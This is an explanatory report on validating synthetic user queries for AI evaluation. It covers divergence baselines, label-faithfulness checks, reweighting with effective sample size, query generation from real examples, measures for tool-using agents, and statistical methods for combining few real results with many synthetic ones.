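Removing the cues that mark a query as machine-written can also hide its other problems. In *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026), a language model served as a detector, estimating how likely each answer to a course exercise was to be machine-written. On a reflection question, it separated generated answers from students' answers with an effect size of 0.84, where 1 is complete separation. When the generator was told to make typos, the effect size fell to 0.13. On a short-answer question, the detector rated the students' answers as more likely to be machine-written than generated answers with typos such as "becoz". Typos can make a query look human without correcting its topic or removing facts that a real user would have left out.

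Asking people how realistic prompts seem is a weaker test. Chalkidis gave three people sets of three prompts (one real, one generated by a language model and one made from a template) and had them rank the prompts in each set by how likely a person was to have typed them. The average ranks were 1.25 for real prompts, 1.26 for generated ones and 1.53 for templates. But the three people agreed only weakly, at 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the near tie doesn't show that the generated prompts match real ones.

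### Measuring how much real samples differ

Two samples of real queries never match exactly, so the developers need to know how much difference to expect. For two samples of $n$ queries from the same population, sorted into $K$ categories, the average JS divergence is roughly

$$\frac{K-1}{4n \ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

With 200 queries in each sample, the divergence expected by chance is about 0.004 bits for the three levels of completeness and 0.047 bits for all 27 combinations. A divergence of 0.05 bits would be a clear difference if measured on completeness alone, but could be due to chance if measured across all the combinations. The formula for these estimates becomes unreliable when many categories are nearly empty.

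A baseline from real data is better because it also includes differences between users. The developers can divide the real users at random into two groups, draw a sample from each, and measure the divergence between the samples. Dividing by user matters because one person's messages resemble each other, and a classifier could learn to recognize that person. All the samples, including the synthetic one, should be the same size. Smaller real samples would differ more by chance, which would raise the baseline and make the synthetic set look better than it is.

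Repeating the split many times shows how much the baseline varies, as the repeated subsamples did for the Warsaw chatbot. The simulator study also paired users with similar goals, so its baseline didn't include differences in what people wanted. The health assistant's team could also compare September's queries with October's. If the synthetic queries are closer to October's than September's are, they may already be as good a guide as last month's logs.

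The choice of real sample still affects the results. In the car searches, changing the reference set changed which prompts seemed best. Generated queries may diverge little from survey answers but substantially from real traffic.

### Checking faithfulness and testing the decision

None of these comparisons can show whether each query matches its attribute combination. If the generator writes complete queries for half of the "partial" labels and partial queries for half of the "complete" labels, the totals may look right even though half the labels are wrong.

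For the hand check, someone reads a random sample of synthetic queries without seeing the attribute combinations used to generate them, writes down the attributes they can infer, and compares these with the intended ones. The sample should include queries that an automatic filter didn't flag as well as those it did. If 100 random queries contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

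Chalkidis ran this kind of check with two people. Their labels matched the generated prompts' intended political stance with a score of 0.97 and the intended topic with 0.92. The topic score fell to 0.81 for prompts that asked for the model's opinion, because some prompts about wars did not specify which war. Real users might be just as vague, so a query can be realistic and still have an unreliable label.

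The last step is to check whether the differences would change the decision. In the earlier example, System A beats System B only if complete queries are more than one and a half times as common as bare ones. If a sample of 200 real queries includes 40 complete ones and 100 bare ones, the mix clearly favors B, even though the exact shares are uncertain.

This reasoning assumes that the scores on each kind of query are right. You can test this by running both systems on the sample of real queries. If exactly one of the two systems succeeds on a fifth of the queries, a sample of 200 gives the difference between their scores to within about six points, and a sample of 500 to within about four. The true difference between A and B is 5.5 points, so 200 queries might not be enough.

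Generated queries still need this test even when their wording is realistic. Chalkidis measured the political leaning of the same models with templated and generated prompts on the same topics, and the results differed systematically. When the user's stance was neutral, templates exaggerated the model's leaning in the direction of the inserted phrase. There were too few real prompts to show how close the generated ones came to the right answer.

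### Reweighting the health assistant's queries

Suppose the generated queries are 70% complete, 25% partial and 5% bare, while real queries are 20%, 30% and 50%. The weight for each kind is its real share divided by its generated share.

| Kind of query | Generated queries | Real share | Weight | Count after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 700 | 20% | 0.29 | 200 |
| Partial | 250 | 30% | 1.2 | 300 |
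| Bare | 50 | 50% | 10 | 500 |

The weighted set has the right shares, but half of its average now depends on 50 queries. If one more bare query fails, the average drops by a full percentage point. The effective sample size measures this loss of precision. It is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{700 \times 0.286^2 + 250 \times 1.2^2 + 50 \times 10^2} \approx 185$$

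The weighted average is about as precise as a plain average of 185 queries, if scores vary by similar amounts within each kind. Its margin of error is about seven points instead of three.

If the developers had started with equal shares, the weights would be 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5, and the effective sample size would be about 877. Equal shares are therefore a sensible choice for a team that doesn't yet know its real traffic.

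Weighting queries is better than discarding some to get the right proportions, because with only 50 bare queries the developers could keep at most 100 in total. Generating more bare queries would be better still, and it costs little unless people have to grade the answers. Weighting can't correct for a kind of query that is missing from the set.

When several attributes differ, the weights should use the shares of their combinations, not of each attribute separately.

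Reweighting also assumes that generated bare queries are as hard as real ones. For example, the generated ones might be easier because the generator always names the symptom clearly. Systems A and B could then both score 60% on generated bare queries, while on real ones A scores 40% and B scores 55%.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Generated set, no weights | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Generated set, reweighted | 69.0% | 67.0% |
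| Real traffic | 59.0% | 64.5% |

Reweighting brings A's score closer to the truth but leaves it ten points too high, and A still appears to be the better system.

The developers could fix this by replacing the generated bare queries with real ones. With a sample of 100 real bare queries, they could measure A's score on bare queries to within about ten points. Bare queries make up half of the traffic, so this adds an uncertainty of about five points to the overall average. If real queries are scarce, it makes sense to use them for the kind of query with the most weight and the least certain score.

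### Generating queries from real material

Giving the generator real material to imitate can also narrow the gap. CASTLE, the generator that Wei and colleagues built for Airbnb, receives an example query and two homes from the same past search, one that a guest booked or looked at closely and one that attracted less interest. It then writes a new query that fits the first home better than the second. Before launch, the examples came from about 500 survey answers. After launch, the researchers also tried examples from real users.

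| | Real users | Survey answers | Generated from survey answers | Generated from real queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 4.4 words | 7.2 words | 6.2 words | 5.5 words |
| One or two words | 34.9% | 15.6% | 3.9% | 8.1% |
| Nine words or more | 10.0% | 27.6% | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| Features mentioned, such as a pool | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| KL divergence from real lengths | – | 0.15 | 1.01 | 0.75 |

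The survey answers were furthest from real queries in average length, but their distribution of lengths was by far the closest. Even with real examples, the generator left out most of the very short queries. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the detailed descriptions of the homes, which lead it to include too much detail. Where a real user types "cabin", it might write "cozy mountain cabin near ski resort". Real examples seem to help, but the uncertainty ranges for 1.01 and 0.75 overlap.

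The generated queries mentioned different kinds of features, such as location or amenities, in nearly the same proportions as real queries, with a KL divergence of 0.08. A team that checked only this distribution would not notice that each query mentioned too many features.

Airbnb checks each day's batch of generated queries before using it, but the length check compares the batch with the example queries. When those examples are survey answers, a batch can pass and still be wordier than real queries. To correct this after launch, Airbnb's procedure adds up to 200 real queries a week to the examples, sampling separately from four length ranges so that short queries are included.

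Training on CASTLE's queries raised one search model's accuracy from 79.0% to 96.7%, but the test queries were also synthetic, so the result doesn't show how much the model improved on real searches. IKEA's experience is a reason to check this.

Human examples also helped in scientific search. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026) describes a query generator that is given human-written queries as examples. In blind comparisons of 150 of its queries with human ones, reviewers mostly saw no difference in realism. Language models without this method wrote queries that were too specific and formal.

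*Automating Generation of Long-Form Queries* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes how long requests for the 2025 TREC test of RAG systems were made from short, existing queries. The researchers took queries from earlier TREC and MS MARCO collections and grouped those with similar meanings. Two language models each turned a group into a request of two or three sentences, then rewrote each other's version. A person chose the best of the four results. The final test had 105 of these requests, called narratives.

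One narrative combines questions about the scientific meaning of "community", grassroots organizations and nation-building. Each of these interests has a real source, but the combination may not, because the queries in a group came from a pool rather than one person's search session. The instructions also allowed the model to add a related topic. Each group becomes one narrative no matter how many queries it contains, so the narratives don't preserve how common each topic was.

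Upadhyay and colleagues tested realism with 25 generated narratives and 25 that people had written for a TREC test in 2006. By majority vote, three reviewers labeled 11 of the generated narratives (44%) and 19 of the human ones (76%) as human. GPT-5 had already rewritten the generated narratives to match the older style, which describes what "the analyst" wants to know, so the result doesn't show that the narratives resemble what people type into a chatbot.

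### Checking tasks for agents that use tools

Similar wording isn't enough when the system under test is an agent that searches, books or edits files. Two requests can look alike but require different tools. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, propose additional measures for such tasks:

- whether the recorded tool calls and final answer actually complete the task
- how often the tasks use each tool
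- how many calls each task needs, and which tool tends to follow which
- whether agents find the synthetic tasks as hard as the real ones
- whether both sets rank the agents in the same order

One way to compare tool use is to add up the absolute differences between each tool's share in real tasks and its share in synthetic tasks, then halve the sum. If search, booking and cancellation make up 60%, 30% and 10% of tool use in real tasks, and 60%, 40% and 0% in synthetic tasks, the distance is 0.10. This distance is small even though the synthetic tasks never test cancellation.

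Wang and colleagues also show that restoring variety to a dataset can make some of its tasks invalid. They started with 225 conversations about tourist attractions and removed most examples of four types, such as sports. Replacing words in the remaining requests restored some of the variety but lowered the share of valid tasks from 100% to 82%. For example, a request for sports attractions might still lead to a question about museums. Generating new conversations with GPT-4o-mini raised variety almost to its original level and kept 99% of the tasks valid. A smaller Llama model kept 98% valid, but its conversations resembled the originals much less.

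In another experiment, the researchers hid words in the original requests and had a model fill them in. As they hid more words, the pattern of tool use moved further from the original, but the ranking of three agents hardly changed. The agents' models ranged from one to eight billion parameters, so the ranking was probably easy to preserve. The "real" tasks in these experiments came from existing benchmarks, so it is unclear which measures best predict results with actual users.

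### What to do before launch

A team with no users can survey people to collect substitutes for real queries. In Airbnb's survey, each participant responded to a scenario, such as a week-long solo work trip to a major city. Wei and colleagues used several scenarios for each of five types of trip, then removed answers that contained Airbnb's own terms, such as "Superhost". A survey like this shows some of the words people use, but it can't show how often each need arises, because the researchers chose the scenarios.

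Public logs contain needs that nobody assigned to the users, but they come from another product and an earlier period. A small pilot comes closest to real use. Its main bias is the choice of testers, who may also write more carefully because they know the team will read their messages. A pilot with 100 queries will probably miss a need that accounts for one query in 200.

With these sources, the team can report which requests fail, give a separate score for each kind of request, and show how the average changes across several plausible mixes of requests. It can't claim that any of these averages is the score its users will see, or that the better of two systems with close scores will remain better after launch. Matching the survey or public log more closely doesn't change this.

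Past launches can help estimate the error in synthetic results. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) proposes using the gaps between real and synthetic results on earlier tasks to estimate how far off the next synthetic result might be.

Suppose a company has launched nine similar assistants and knows their real scores precisely. Each scored between 5 and 25 points lower on real queries than on generated ones. If a tenth assistant scores 82% on generated queries, its real score should be between 57% and 77%. This range has at least an 80% chance of containing the real score if the new assistant can be treated as another draw from the same pool of products. Raising that chance to 90% with this method would require at least 19 earlier launches.

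Tan and Zrnic tested the method on 33 average ratings from a US election survey, using GPT-3.5's simulated answers. Ordinary confidence intervals based only on the simulated answers contained the real average in 3% of cases. The new intervals, which used errors from the survey four years earlier, contained it in 97%. They were typically about 30 points wide on a 100-point scale, which shows how little one could learn from the simulated answers alone.

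The guarantee weakens if the new task differs from the old ones. Nine shopping assistants may reveal little about a health assistant.

### Combining a few real results with many synthetic ones

Several statistical methods can combine real results with synthetic ones, but they need different data. Prediction-powered inference uses people's grades on a small set of answers to correct a model's grades on a much larger set. For example, suppose a grader model passes 75% of answers to 5,000 real queries. People also grade the answers to 200 of those queries and pass 70%, while the model passes 76% of the same answers. The model's pass rate is 6 points higher than people's, so the corrected estimate is 75 − 6 = 69%.

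This method corrects the grader's errors, not the queries. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) explains that it assumes the graded and ungraded inputs come from the same distribution. Applied to 5,000 generated queries, it would give a better estimate of the score on generated queries, but not necessarily on real ones.

In *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025) generate each synthetic text from a particular real text, so the two are related. They then use the labeled examples to estimate how well errors on the synthetic data predict errors on the real data. The synthetic data makes the estimate more precise if the errors are predictive; otherwise it has essentially no effect on the estimate, at least in large samples.

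When labels were scarce, the method reduced the average squared error by more than half in tests on tasks such as measuring how hedging affects the perceived politeness of online requests. Estimates from the synthetic data alone were badly biased. The method needs many real texts, even if only a few have labels, so it suits a team with logs and a small grading budget better than one without logs.

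*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a more cautious method, which uses the synthetic data when that data is good and falls back on the real data otherwise. This keeps the error rate below a chosen limit without assumptions about the synthetic data. Tan and Zrnic point out that this safeguard also limits the benefit. At best, the result is as precise as an analysis of the real data alone that permits a slightly higher error rate.

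Tan and Zrnic suggest calculating one interval from the real sample and another from the synthetic results and past errors, then keeping only the overlap. Suppose the tenth assistant succeeds on 58 of 100 real queries. A 90% interval from those queries runs from about 50% to 66%, and its overlap with the earlier 80% range is 57% to 66%. The two intervals' chances of error, 10% and 20%, add up, so the overlap has a confidence of at least 70%. The 100 real queries alone would give a 70% interval from about 53% to 63%, which is nearly as narrow, so the synthetic results add very little. They would add much more if the gaps at the nine earlier launches had all been between 22 and 26 points, because the overlap would then be only 56% to 60%.
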